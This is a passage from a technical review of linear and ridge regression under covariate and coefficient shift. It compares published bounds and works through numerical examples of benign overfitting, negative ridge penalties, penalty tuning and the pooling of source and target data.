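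The sum over minor directions is the risk added by the fitted noise. Diluting this noise requires many minor directions in the source. If their source variances are all equal, the noise spreads evenly over their coefficients, and the added risk depends only on the total target variance in those directions. In the example, each minor coefficient has a variance of about $0.001\sigma^2$, so a total target variance of 10 adds about $0.01\sigma^2$ to the risk, whether it is spread over 10,000 directions or concentrated in 10.

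Tang and colleagues conclude that only the overall size of the target's minor variance matters, not its spectrum. This is true of the variance, but the bias bound depends on the largest minor target variance. Concentrating the same total minor variance in 10 directions raises $t_{\max}/\tilde\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. This dependence arises because ridge shrinkage leaves part of the signal unexplained, and the minor coefficients also fit that part.

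The bias bound can fail when part of the signal lies in the minor directions. The interpolator learns almost nothing about the coefficients there, so they add about $\sum_{j>k}t_j\beta_j^2$ to the target risk when the two matrices share eigenvectors. Suppose the whole signal is one minor coefficient of 1, and the target variance is 0.1 in every minor direction and unchanged in the major ones. The true bias is about 0.1, but the bound gives $0.001\times(1+1)=0.002$ times a constant. No constant is large enough in general, because splitting the minor source variance over more directions sends the bound to zero and leaves the true bias near 0.1. The lower bound of Mallinar and colleagues includes the missing term. This failure does not occur when the signal lies entirely in the major directions.

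Tang and colleagues tested the bound with 10 major directions, $n_S^2$ minor directions of variance $n_S^{-1.5}$, and the signal entirely in the major directions. The example above is the case $n_S = 100$. They increased the shift in the major or the minor directions by factors of 5, 25 and 100. Larger shifts raised the interpolator's excess risk, but at every shift the risk fell roughly like $1/n_S$ as the number of samples grew.

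### Ridge regression and principal component regression

Ridge regression does worse when the target varies strongly in the source's minor directions. Tang and colleagues consider a source with $k$ major directions of variance 1 and about $\sqrt{n_S}$ minor directions of variance about $1/\sqrt{n_S}$. The target has variance 1 in every direction, and the signal lies in the major directions.

Up to constants, and for a small penalty, the main terms of the risk are

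$$\underbrace{\lambda^2\|\beta\|^2}_{\text{shrinkage}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n_S\,(n_S^{-1/2}+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{noise in minor directions}} .$$

With no penalty, or with $\lambda = n_S^{-1/2}$, the noise term remains a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$ however large the sample is. A larger penalty reduces the noise term but shrinks the signal more. The best trade-off, $\lambda$ of order $n_S^{-1/4}$, gives a risk of order $1/\sqrt{n_S}$. Tang and colleagues prove that no ridge penalty gives a faster rate. If the target had no variance in the minor directions, a penalty of $n_S^{-1/2}$ with the same source would give a rate of $1/n_S$.

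Principal component regression (PCR) avoids the compromise. It estimates the $k$ directions in which the source inputs vary most, runs least squares on those alone, and sets all other coefficients to zero. Up to constants, its risk is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{T,k}\Sigma_{S,k}^{-1}\big) + \|\beta\|^2\Big(\frac{s_1}{s_k}\Big)^2\|\Sigma_T\|\,\Delta^2,$$

where $\Sigma_{S,k}$ and $\Sigma_{T,k}$ are the parts of the two matrices for the major directions, and $\Delta$ is the error in estimating those directions. $\Delta^2$ shrinks like $1/n_S$ if the major and minor variances are well separated and the total source variance is not much larger than $s_1$. Both terms then fall like $1/n_S$.

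The approximate risks below are for 10,000 samples, 10 major and 100 minor directions, a noise variance of 0.1 and a coefficient vector of length 1.

| Estimator | Excess target risk |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.1 |
| Ridge with the best penalty (about 0.05) | 0.005 |
| PCR, with half the data for each step | 0.0004 |

This case has only 110 features, so no estimator here interpolates the training data. The slow rate comes from shrinking all directions with one penalty. It is consistent with the $1/n_S$ rate of least squares for a fixed pair of populations, because here the source changes with the sample size. An interpolator has the same weakness. In the earlier example with 10,000 minor directions, raising the target variance in every minor direction to 1 would increase the noise term from $0.01\sigma^2$ to $10\sigma^2$.

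In the paper's simulations of this case, the risk of PCR fell like $n_S^{-0.99}$. The best of four ridge penalties was $n_S^{-1/4}$, as predicted, and the risk of ridge regression with that penalty fell like $n_S^{-0.48}$. With some other penalties, the risk did not fall towards zero.

PCR does well here because the signal lies exactly in the directions it keeps. PCR loses any signal in the other directions, and more data does not recover that signal. Partial least squares, which also uses the outputs to choose directions, has a related problem. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* shows that with a fixed number of components, the source and target versions of partial least squares can approach different coefficients even though the true coefficients are equal. To correct this, it reweights the source moments before choosing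 the components.

Interpolation already shrinks the coefficients, and sometimes a negative ridge penalty, which shrinks them less, is better. Patil and colleagues give an example with 1.5 times as many features as samples in which covariate shift alone makes the best penalty negative. Whether this happens depends on how the signal lines up with the target inputs, and it cannot happen if the coefficients point in a random direction.

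### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Mallinar and colleagues ask when the interpolator does better on the target than on the source. They call such a shift beneficial, and a shift that raises the excess risk malignant. In their main case, the shift multiplies every major variance by $\alpha$ and every minor variance by $\omega$. Up to constants, the variance then changes by

$$\sigma^2\Big[(\alpha-1)\frac{k}{n_S} + (\omega-1)\frac{n_S}{R_k}\Big].$$

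The shift is malignant if both variances rise and beneficial if both fall. If they move in opposite directions, the result depends on which term is larger. The model is mildly overparameterized when the minor term dominates, and severely so when there are so many minor directions that the major term dominates.

| Shift | Mild overparameterization | Severe overparameterization |
|---|---|---|
| Major variances rise, minor fall | beneficial | malignant |
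| Major variances fall, minor rise | malignant | beneficial |

One simulation used 60 samples and 10 major directions. The shift doubled the variances in the major directions and cut those in the minor directions to a tenth. Ignoring constants, the two terms balance at $R_k = 324$, or 334 features. As the theory predicts, the shift was beneficial just above 60 features and became malignant as features were added.

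Total variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a shift helps. In another simulation, with 500 samples, 70 major directions and 4,830 minor ones, the total rose slightly from 94.15 to 94.45, but the shift helped because the minor variances fell by 35%. Severe overparameterization can also require very many features. With 50 samples and slowly declining source variances, 2,000 features were not quite enough for the effect to reverse.

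The taxonomy ignores bias. Mallinar and colleagues justify this with the simulation of 4,830 minor directions, where they report a bias below $10^{-16}$. That figure cannot be right, because the coefficient vector had length 1 and a random direction, so nearly all of the signal was in minor directions with variance 0.005. The lost signal alone gives a bias of more than 0.004. That bias is still small compared with a variance of roughly $0.24\sigma^2$, unless the noise is very low.

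Bias can dominate in other cases. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) derives the exact risk with a single major direction and minor variances of 1. The minor directions act like a ridge penalty of about $d/n_S$, which grows as features are added. If the major variance equals this penalty and the major direction contains the whole signal, the interpolator halves that direction's coefficient, and the excess risk grows like $d/(4n_S)$. Li and Sonthalia call this catastrophic overfitting, but a model that always predicts zero has a risk about four times as large. To keep the bias small, the major variance must grow faster than $(d/n_S)^2$, so adding features helps only if their total variance stays small enough.

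### Blurred images, noisy images and neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues also trained interpolators to tell dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. They tested the interpolators on clean photographs and on copies with blur or random noise. Blurring lowers the variance of the inputs, and noise adds variance in the minor directions. Accuracy was higher on the blurred images than on the clean ones, and lower on the noisy ones.

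| Training images | Excess error, blurred | Excess error, noisy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.303 | 0.467 | 0.164 |
| 500 | 0.252 | 0.313 | 0.061 |

These errors come from training without label noise. The smaller training set gave lower errors and a smaller difference between the two corruptions, which Mallinar and colleagues attribute to greater overparameterization. With 2,000 images, the sample size is closer to the number of features, and interpolators are most sensitive to noise when the two are about equal. A ridge penalty could reduce this sensitivity without discarding data.

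They also combined the two filters so that the major variances fell and the minor ones rose. This lowered the error under severe overparameterization and raised it under mild overparameterization. When they instead added noise to the 200 highest-variance directions of blurred images, the pattern reversed. Both results match the taxonomy, although the two matrices do not share eigenvectors and no linear model generated the labels. But blurring is probably not pure covariate shift. It changes the pixels but not the label, so the best coefficients for blurred images may differ from those for clean ones.

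For neural networks, the number of input features mattered more than the number of parameters. Networks with three hidden layers were trained on 200 simulated cases until they fitted the noisy outputs almost exactly. They behaved like the linear interpolator when the inputs had 2,000 features, but with 20 features both kinds of shift raised their error, even though the hidden layers had 512 or 2,048 units. Blur and noise also both raised the error of ResNet18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters trained on 50,000 photographs, though blur raised it less. The linear theory is therefore a poor guide to large networks trained on more samples than input features.

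### What the two analyses assume

Mallinar and colleagues assume that $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ share their eigenvectors and that the source inputs have independent coordinates after rescaling. Tang and colleagues need neither assumption but do not allow a coefficient gap. When both sets of assumptions hold, the two variance bounds agree up to constants at $\lambda = 0$. Mallinar and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the variance, while Tang and colleagues have lower bounds only for particular cases.

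The bias bounds differ much more. In the example with 100 samples and no shift, where the coefficient vector has length 1 in the major directions, Mallinar and colleagues' upper bound is about 10.8 and Tang and colleagues' is about 0.01, ignoring constants in both. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1, so the larger bound is uninformative.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, allow the source and target to differ in both their covariance eigenvectors and their coefficients, and also use labelled target data. Their method interpolates the source data, then moves to the nearest coefficient vector that fits the target data. If $\Sigma_S = \alpha\Sigma_T$ with $\alpha > 1$, the bias is the same as without covariate shift, and the variance that the source adds is divided by $\alpha$. They call this a free-lunch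 shift. Their upper bounds improve similarly when only the leading eigenvectors agree.

The paper's general variance bound contains the reciprocal of the smallest source variance, a factor of 1,000 in the example, so it can be very loose when the minor variances are small. Its analysis also requires the ratio of target to source variance to stay bounded in every direction. This excludes the case where ridge regression is slow, because the ratio there grows like $\sqrt{n_S}$.

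## Ridge regression when the coefficients change

When the coefficients change and the analyst has no target labels, the only choice left in ridge regression is the penalty $\lambda$, which is usually set by cross-validation on the source. With $\lambda$ set this way, more source data can raise the target error. When the features have equal variances, whether it does depends only on how $\beta_T$ compares with $\beta_S$, not on the noise level.

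### The exact risk

In the proportional limit, $d$ and $n_S$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\varphi = d/n_S$, and the excess target risk converges to a value that does not depend on the sample. Nguyen and colleagues derive a formula for this value for ridge regression with Gaussian inputs, and Patil and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a wider range of inputs.

Both versions rely on an effective penalty $\mu$, the solution of

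$$\mu = \lambda + \frac{\mu}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}\big[\Sigma_S(\Sigma_S+\mu I)^{-1}\big].$$

The last term is the extra shrinkage that comes from having few samples per feature. It is the exact counterpart of the penalty that the minor directions supply in benign overfitting. With $M = (\Sigma_S+\mu I)^{-1}$, the excess target risk approaches

$$\underbrace{\delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta}_{\text{gap}} - \underbrace{2\mu\,\delta^\top\Sigma_T M\beta_S}_{\text{cross term}} + \underbrace{\mu^2\beta_S^\top M(\Sigma_T+v\Sigma_S)M\beta_S}_{\text{shrinkage}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2 v}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad v = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S M^2)}{n_S-\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S^2M^2)} .$$

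These are the four terms of the finite-sample ridge formula, with $\mu$ in place of $\lambda$ and $\Sigma_S$ in place of its sample version. The $v$ in the shrinkage term is new and comes from random variation in the source inputs.

As in finite samples, $\delta$ affects only the bias, through the gap and the cross term. It does not make the fit less stable, so an analyst who refits the model on fresh source samples and gets nearly the same coefficients learns nothing about $\delta$.

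### When more source data hurts

Suppose that every feature has variance 1 in both populations and that the features are uncorrelated, so $\Sigma_S=\Sigma_T=I$. Let $\kappa$ be the length of $\beta_T$ divided by the length of $\beta_S$, and $\theta$ the angle between the two vectors. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero, and its excess target risk is $\kappa^2\|\beta_S\|^2$. With unlimited source data, the best penalty for the source is zero and the estimate equals $\beta_S$, so the risk is

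$$\|\beta_S-\beta_T\|^2 = (1-2\kappa\cos\theta+\kappa^2)\,\|\beta_S\|^2 .$$

Unlimited source data gives lower test error than no data only if $\kappa\cos\theta > 1/2$. For example, if $\beta_T = 0.4\beta_S$, predicting zero adds $0.16\|\beta_S\|^2$ to the test error, while using the true source coefficients adds $0.36\|\beta_S\|^2$.

The product $\kappa\cos\theta$ is the number by which to multiply $\beta_S$ to get as close as possible to $\beta_T$. If that number is closer to 1 than to 0, the source coefficients are a better estimate of $\beta_T$ than the zero vector is.

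Nguyen and colleagues point out that between these two extremes the risk always moves in one direction, provided that $\lambda$ minimizes the source error. That penalty is $\lambda = \varphi\sigma^2/\|\beta_S\|^2$. A short calculation shows why the risk behaves this way. On average, the ridge estimate $\hat\beta$ equals $c\,\beta_S$ with $c = 1/(1+\mu)$, and $c$ rises from 0 to 1 as the sample grows. At the best source penalty, multiplying $\hat\beta$ by a constant cannot reduce the source error any further. This requires $\|\hat\beta\|^2 = \hat\beta^\top\beta_S$, which equals $c\|\beta_S\|^2$ in the limit. Hence

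$$\|\hat\beta-\beta_T\|^2 = \|\hat\beta\|^2 - 2\hat\beta^\top\beta_T+\|\beta_T\|^2 = \|\beta_S\|^2\big[\kappa^2 + c\,(1-2\kappa\cos\theta)\big].$$

The risk is linear in $c$, and its slope changes sign at $\kappa\cos\theta = 1/2$. The noise determines how fast $c$ rises but not the sign of the slope. The table gives the risk as a multiple of $\|\beta_S\|^2$ when the signal and the noise have equal variance.

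| Samples per feature | $c$ | No shift | $\beta_T = 0.6\beta_S$ | $\beta_T=0.4\beta_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The same threshold applies to other kinds of change. If the coefficient vector keeps its length but rotates, more data hurts once the angle exceeds 60 degrees. If some features keep their coefficients and the rest stop predicting the output, then $\kappa\cos\theta$ is the share of $\|\beta_S\|^2$ that belongs to the features that keep their coefficients, and more data hurts once that share falls below half. A smaller change is enough if coefficients reverse sign. If those coefficients account for a share $f$ of $\|\beta_S\|^2$, then $\kappa\cos\theta = 1-2f$, and more data hurts once $f$ exceeds a quarter.

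For any $\Sigma_T$, comparing the two extremes shows that unlimited source data is useful when $\beta_S^\top\Sigma_T\beta_T > \tfrac12\,\beta_S^\top\Sigma_T\beta_S$. For the same change in coefficients, the data can therefore be useful on one target and harmful on another, depending on the directions in which the target inputs vary. When the features have unequal variances, the two extremes no longer determine what happens between them.

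### Features with unequal variances

Ridge regression needs fewer samples to learn the coefficients of high-variance features than those of low-variance features. Nguyen and colleagues study a model in which half of the features have ten times the variance of the other half. Each half accounts for half of the signal, the noise has the same variance as the signal, and $\lambda$ again minimizes the source error. The table shows the risk given by their formula, as a fraction of the source signal's variance, when either the low-variance or the high-variance features stop predicting the output in the target.

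| Samples per feature | No shift | Low-variance features stop working | High-variance features stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the gap is in the low-variance features, the risk first falls as the model learns the high-variance coefficients, which are still correct. The gap does harm only later, when the model has enough data to learn the low-variance coefficients, which are wrong for the target. An analyst who suspects such a gap has a reason to stop early or to drop the low-variance directions, as principal component regression does.

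When the gap is in the high-variance features, the risk rises at small sample sizes. With two samples per feature, the model has learned most of the wrong coefficients and less than half of the right ones, so its risk is nearly twice that of a model that always predicts zero. More data then lowers the risk, but in this example never below its starting value. In either case, a test at one sample size can therefore mislead about the effect of collecting more data.

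Double descent also makes the error rise and fall as data is added. With a fixed penalty and equal-variance features, the variance peaks at $1+\lambda$ features per sample, even if the source and target are identical. Choosing $\lambda$ well removes that peak. The model in the table already uses the best penalty for the source, so the rises there have a different cause.

### Transformers and images

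Nguyen and colleagues also tested the theory on transformers. Each input was a list of example pairs $(x,y)$ followed by a new $x$, and the network had to predict its $y$. The networks had eight layers and trained on about a million different 32-dimensional coefficient vectors. Earlier work had argued that transformers trained this way learn to do ridge regression.

At test time, the examples followed $\beta_S$ but the answer to the last query followed $\beta_T$. For both shrunken and rotated coefficients, the errors closely matched the formula. More examples lowered the error when the shift was weak and raised it when the shift was strong.

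This is good evidence that the formula is accurate with as few as 32 features and that the network behaves like ridge regression. It is weaker evidence about how transformers respond to model shift in general. The network has no information about $\beta_T$, so if it behaves like ridge regression on the examples, the theory already implies its error on the shifted query.

The errors of networks trained on features with unequal variances matched those of ridge regression with a penalty on each coefficient proportional to its feature's variance. This is equivalent to rescaling all features to the same variance first. In the two-variance model, let $\kappa_+$ be the factor by which the high-variance coefficients shrink. After rescaling, $\kappa\cos\theta$ equals $(1+\kappa_+)/2$, which is at least 1/2 as long as those coefficients do not change sign. More data then never increases the test error,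 and the early peak disappears. On the same test, networks trained on equal-variance features had a higher peak than the theory predicts for ordinary ridge regression.

For a test with real inputs, they trained logistic regression on 10,000 to 60,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). They split the test images into principal components and shuffled the low-variance components between images. The shuffled components kept their distribution but no longer carried information about the label. When only a few components remained intact, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. The shift was artificial and the task was classification, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not the threshold of 1/2.

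### When the best penalty is negative

Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards zero, but a larger estimate sometimes suits the target better. With a negative $\lambda$, the ridge factor $s/(s+\lambda)$ for a direction with sample variance $s$ exceeds 1, which enlarges the coefficient. Kim and Oh (2025) show in *A Ridge Too Far* that the enlargement is greatest in the directions with the least variance, and that the fit breaks down when $-\lambda$ reaches the smallest sample variance. For many features of variance 1, this limit is $\lambda = -(1-\sqrt\varphi)^2$, where $\varphi$ is the ratio of features to samples. With half as many features as samples, the limit is about $-0.086$.

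*Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) points out that even without a shift, a negative penalty can be useful when there are more features than samples, because it can cancel the implicit penalty from many weak directions. In the formula above, $\mu$ equals $\varphi - 1$ at $\lambda = 0$ for equal-variance features with $\varphi > 1$, and a negative $\lambda$ lowers $\mu$.

#### Covariate shift alone

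Patil and colleagues determine when a shift makes the target's best penalty negative. If the coefficients stay the same and there are fewer features than samples, the best penalty is never negative, whatever $\Sigma_T$ is. In the limit, the bias is zero at $\lambda=0$, and making $\lambda$ negative only adds variance.

With more features than samples, the answer depends on the direction of $\beta$. For a source with $\Sigma_S = I$, the best penalty is negative if

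$$\beta^\top\Sigma_T\beta \;>\; \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_T}{d}\Big[\|\beta\|^2 + \Big(\frac{\varphi}{\varphi-1}\Big)^3\sigma^2\Big].$$

The left side is the signal's variance in the target. Without noise, the condition means that the target inputs vary more along $\beta$ than in an average direction. The interpolator recovers only a fraction $1/\varphi$ of each coefficient on average, and this shrinkage matters more when the target inputs vary a lot along $\beta$. Noise makes a negative penalty less favorable, particularly when $d$ is close to $n_S$.

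Their example with 1.5 features per sample only just satisfies the condition. The target variances range from 1/3 to 3 with an average of 1, and $\beta$ is half the sum of the eigenvectors with the smallest and largest target variances. The left side is $0.83$, and since $\|\beta\|^2 = 0.5$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is $0.01$, the right side is $0.5+27\times0.01 = 0.77$. The condition fails once $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.012. With three features per sample, the factor of 27 drops to about 3.4, and the limit on $\sigma^2$ rises to about 0.1.

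If the coefficients point in a random direction, the earlier average-case result applies and the best penalty is the same for every target, so cross-validation on the source finds it. Patil and colleagues caution that real coefficients are unlikely to be this random.

#### Model shift alone

As an earlier example showed, a change in the coefficients alone can make the best penalty negative even with fewer features than samples. Let $\Sigma$ be the second-moment matrix that the two populations share. For nearly noise-free data, Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty is negative if

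$$\beta_S^\top\,\Sigma^2(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-2}\,(\beta_T-\beta_S) > 0 \quad\text{for all } \mu\ge 0 .$$

This alignment condition compares the coefficients mainly in the directions where the inputs vary most. It requires $\beta_T$ to extend further than $\beta_S$ in the direction of $\beta_S$. For equal-variance features, it reduces to $\kappa\cos\theta > 1$.

The required value is higher with noise. Differentiating the risk formula at $\lambda = 0$ for equal-variance features and $\varphi<1$ shows that a slightly negative penalty is better than none exactly when

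$$\kappa\cos\theta \;>\; 1+\frac{\varphi}{(1-\varphi)^2}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\|\beta_S\|^2}.$$

Suppose that all medical prices rise by 10%, so that $\beta_T = 1.1\beta_S$ and $\kappa\cos\theta = 1.1$, and that the signal and the noise have equal variance. With 10 samples per feature, a negative penalty is better only if $\kappa\cos\theta$ exceeds 1.12, so the penalty should not be negative. With 100 samples per feature, the threshold falls to 1.01, and a negative penalty is better. But an analyst who knows about the rise would do better to multiply the predictions by 1.1, because a negative penalty enlarges the coefficients unevenly, the least reliable ones most.

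With more features than samples, the theorem also requires the signal to align with the high-variance directions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It never holds for equal-variance features, yet the risk formula still favours a negative penalty if $\kappa\cos\theta > 1$ and the noise is low enough.

Patil and colleagues also fitted ridge regression to MNIST images to predict the value of the digit. As they removed the fours, then the threes and then the twos from the test images, the best penalty for the test images fell from 1.03 to 0.48, then 0 and then −0.48. Selecting images by label causes label shift, which generally changes both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$, so the experiment does not show which change lowered the best penalty.

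### Tuning on the source or on the target

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether more source data can raise the target risk of ridge regression because they tune $\lambda$ differently. Nguyen and colleagues choose the penalty that minimizes the source error, and they find that more source data can raise the target risk. Patil and colleagues choose the penalty that minimizes the target error, and they prove that the target risk then never rises as samples are added at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the shift in inputs or coefficients.

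The difference is large in the earlier example with $\beta_T = 0.4\beta_S$, equal-variance features, $\|\beta_S\|^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2=1$:

| Samples per feature | $\lambda$ tuned on source | Target risk | $\lambda$ tuned on target | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.17 | 41 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0 |

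As the sample grows, the source-tuned penalty goes to zero, because a precise estimate of $\beta_S$ needs no shrinkage to predict well on the source. The target-tuned penalty approaches 1.5, which multiplies each coefficient by $1/(1+1.5) = 0.4$ and recovers $\beta_T$ exactly. With the target-tuned penalty, more data helps because it makes the estimated direction of $\beta_S$ more precise, while the penalty corrects the length.

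Patil and colleagues prove the general result by comparing ridge regression with averages over subsamples. Suppose we fit ridge regression to every subset of $k$ of the $n$ samples and average the coefficients. Because squared error is convex, the averaged model's target risk is at most the average target risk of the separate fits. In the proportional limit, the averaged model has the same target risk as a single ridge fit to all $n$ samples with a suitable larger penalty. With the right penalty, the full sample is therefore at least as good as any smaller one. When $k=0$, that penalty is infinite and the model predicts zero, so a fit to the full sample with the right penalty is never worse than using no data.

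Tuning the penalty on the source removes this protection. Once the source sample is large, a large penalty no longer reduces the source error, even if predicting zero would be better on the target.

Target tuning prevents harm from extra data, but it doesn't guarantee a good model. With equal-variance features and unlimited data, the lowest risk any penalty can reach is $\kappa^2\sin^2\theta\,\|\beta_S\|^2$ if $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. When $\kappa = 1$ and $\theta$ is 60 degrees, the source-tuned risk stays at $\|\beta_S\|^2$ for every sample size, and the target-tuned risk falls only to $0.75\|\beta_S\|^2$. If $\theta$ is 90 degrees or more, the best penalty is infinite and the source data is useless for ridge regression.

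In an MNIST experiment with 25 to 200 training images, Patil and colleagues found that the risk of target-tuned ridge regression fell steadily under every shift they tried. Accuracy, by contrast, fell in the MNIST experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, but comparing the two does not isolate the effect of tuning because they also used different shifts, sample sizes and prediction tasks.

Target tuning requires target labels, because the same source data is compatible with targets that need very different penalties. Patil and colleagues assume the best penalty is known and do not propose a way to estimate it. Since $\lambda$ is a single number, a modest labelled target sample may be enough to choose it, but an analyst could also use those labels to estimate $\delta$ directly.

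## Combining source and target data

An analyst with labelled data from both populations can fit one model to all of it. The larger sample reduces the variance, but the source cases add bias if the coefficients differ. If the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance, the combined model does worse on the target than a model fitted to target data alone, which researchers call negative transfer.

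### Pooled least squares

Let $n = n_S+n_T$ and $K = X_S^\top X_S + X_T^\top X_T$. Least squares on the pooled data gives

$$\hat\beta = K^{-1}\big(X_S^\top y_S + X_T^\top y_T\big) = \beta_T + K^{-1}X_S^\top X_S\,\delta + \text{noise}.$$

Averaged over the noise, the excess target risk is

$$\underbrace{\big\|K^{-1}X_S^\top X_S\,\delta\big\|^2_{\Sigma_T}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_T K^{-1}\big)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

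Adding source data never increases the variance and never decreases the bias, which is zero without source data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, derive both terms in the proportional limit for $n_T > d$. Let $G = \delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta$ be the gap term from source-only least squares. If the inputs are Gaussian with $\Sigma_S = \Sigma_T$, the risk of the pooled fit approaches

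$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d} + G\left[\Big(\frac{n_S}{n}\Big)^2 + \frac{n_Sn_T}{n^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n-d}\right].$$

The first part of the bracket is the squared share of source data. The second comes from random differences between the two samples' inputs and disappears when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

Target data alone gives a risk of $\sigma^2d/(n_T-d)$. Comparing the two, Yang and colleagues find three cases when $n_T \ge 3d$:

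- If $G \le \sigma^2 d/(n_T-d)$, pooling helps for every $n_S$.
- If $G \ge \sigma^2 n_T/(n_T-d)$, pooling hurts for every $n_S$.
- For values of $G$ in between, pooling helps only up to a certain $n_S$.

With unlimited source data, the pooled estimate approaches $\beta_S$ and its risk approaches $G$, so the lower threshold is the risk of the target-only fit. The upper threshold determines whether the first source case helps. That case's output differs from the target relation by $x^\top\delta$ as well as by noise. If $n_T$ is much larger than $d$, adding the case helps when the mean square of $x^\top\delta$ is below the noise variance.

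The simulations use $d = 100$, $n_T = 300$ and $\sigma = 1/2$. Each population's coefficient vector is the sum of a shared vector and an independent random vector, and the expected squared distance between the two populations' vectors is $2\mu^2$. Using target data alone gives a risk of 0.125. Pooling always helps when $\mu$ is at most 0.25 and never helps when $\mu$ is at least 0.433. The table gives the risk calculated from the formula.

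| Source samples | $\mu = 0.2$ | $\mu = 0.3$ | $\mu = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.134 |
| 300 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.172 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.266 |
| unlimited | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.405 |

At $\mu = 0.3$, the risk is lowest with about 200 source samples, and pooling is worse than using the target data alone beyond about 840. Even at $\mu = 0.2$, where pooling always helps, using 1,000 source samples gives a lower risk than using an unlimited number. The simulated risks matched the formula closely.

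Yang and colleagues therefore suggest adding source data in stages and stopping when performance on the target drops. In 15 experiments on text classification with neural networks, this reduced computation by 65% compared with ordinary training, without losing accuracy. These results support using the procedure to save computation, but not to improve predictions.

Their estimator is slightly more flexible than plain pooling. It is a linear network in which both populations share one hidden unit but have separate output weights, so it can fit source coefficients that are a multiple of the target's. A 10% rise in all medical prices, for example, would cause no bias. With two or more hidden units, the network can fit each population separately, and the source data has no effect on the target model. In the simulations above, the two output weights are nearly equal, so the formula for plain pooling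 applies.

### When a difference in inputs helps

Suppose the source and target have the same coefficients and differ only in their input distributions. Let $\Sigma_T = I$, and let the source variance be $q$ for half the features and $1/q$ for the other half. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of shift lowers the pooled risk when $n_S < n_T$ and raises it when $n_S > n_T$.

In their formula, with $q=16$ and the other values from the example above, the shift lowers the risk from 0.083 to 0.062 for 100 source samples but raises it from 0.023 to 0.041 for 900. Source data with a very strong shift gives nearly exact estimates of half the coefficients and no information about the rest, so adding it roughly halves the risk of the target-only fit. Source data without a shift reduces the risk further than that only if it more than doubles the total sample.

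At $q = 16$, the source inputs have eight times the total variance of the target inputs, and the benefit of the shift comes from this extra variance. If we instead hold the average source variance at 1, the same formula implies that, for any sample sizes, no shift can lower the pooled risk, because the precision gained on high-variance features lowers the risk less than the precision lost on the others raises it.

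When both shifts are present, the source data affects each coefficient more if the source inputs vary more in that direction. The running example has $\Sigma_S = \operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.1)$, $\Sigma_T = I$, $\delta = (0,\,0.3)$, $\sigma^2=1$ and 100 source samples, to which we now add 20 target samples. For the second coefficient, the source contributes $100\times0.1 = 10$ to $K$ and the target contributes 20, so only a third of the gap enters the estimate. If the sample matrices equal the population ones, the bias is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the variance is $1/120+1/30 = 0.042$. The total risk is 0.052, compared with 0.20 from source data alone and 0.10 from target data alone. With 10,000 source samples, nearly the whole gap enters the estimate and the risk rises to 0.088.

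### Pooling when there are more features than samples

If $d$ exceeds the total sample size $n$, the analyst can compute the minimum-norm interpolator of the pooled data. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that the training inputs span, and let $K^\dagger$ be the pseudoinverse of $K$. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Song and colleagues split the bias into three terms:

$$\underbrace{\|(I-P)\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T}}_{\text{lost signal}} + \underbrace{\|K^\dagger X_S^\top X_S\,\delta\|^2_{\Sigma_T}}_{\text{gap}} - \underbrace{2\,\beta_T^\top(I-P)\,\Sigma_T\,K^\dagger X_S^\top X_S\,\delta}_{\text{cross term}} .$$

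If every feature has variance 1 in both populations, the cross term is zero, because the lost signal is perpendicular to the training inputs and the error from the gap lies within their span. The risk then approaches

$$\frac{d-n}{d}\,\|\beta_T\|^2 + \frac{n_S(d-n_S)}{d(d-n)}\,\|\delta\|^2 + \frac{n}{d-n}\,\sigma^2 .$$

More samples recover more of the signal but increase the noise term, which becomes infinite as $n$ approaches $d$. Let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio $\|\beta_T\|^2/\sigma^2$. Pooling lowers the risk only if

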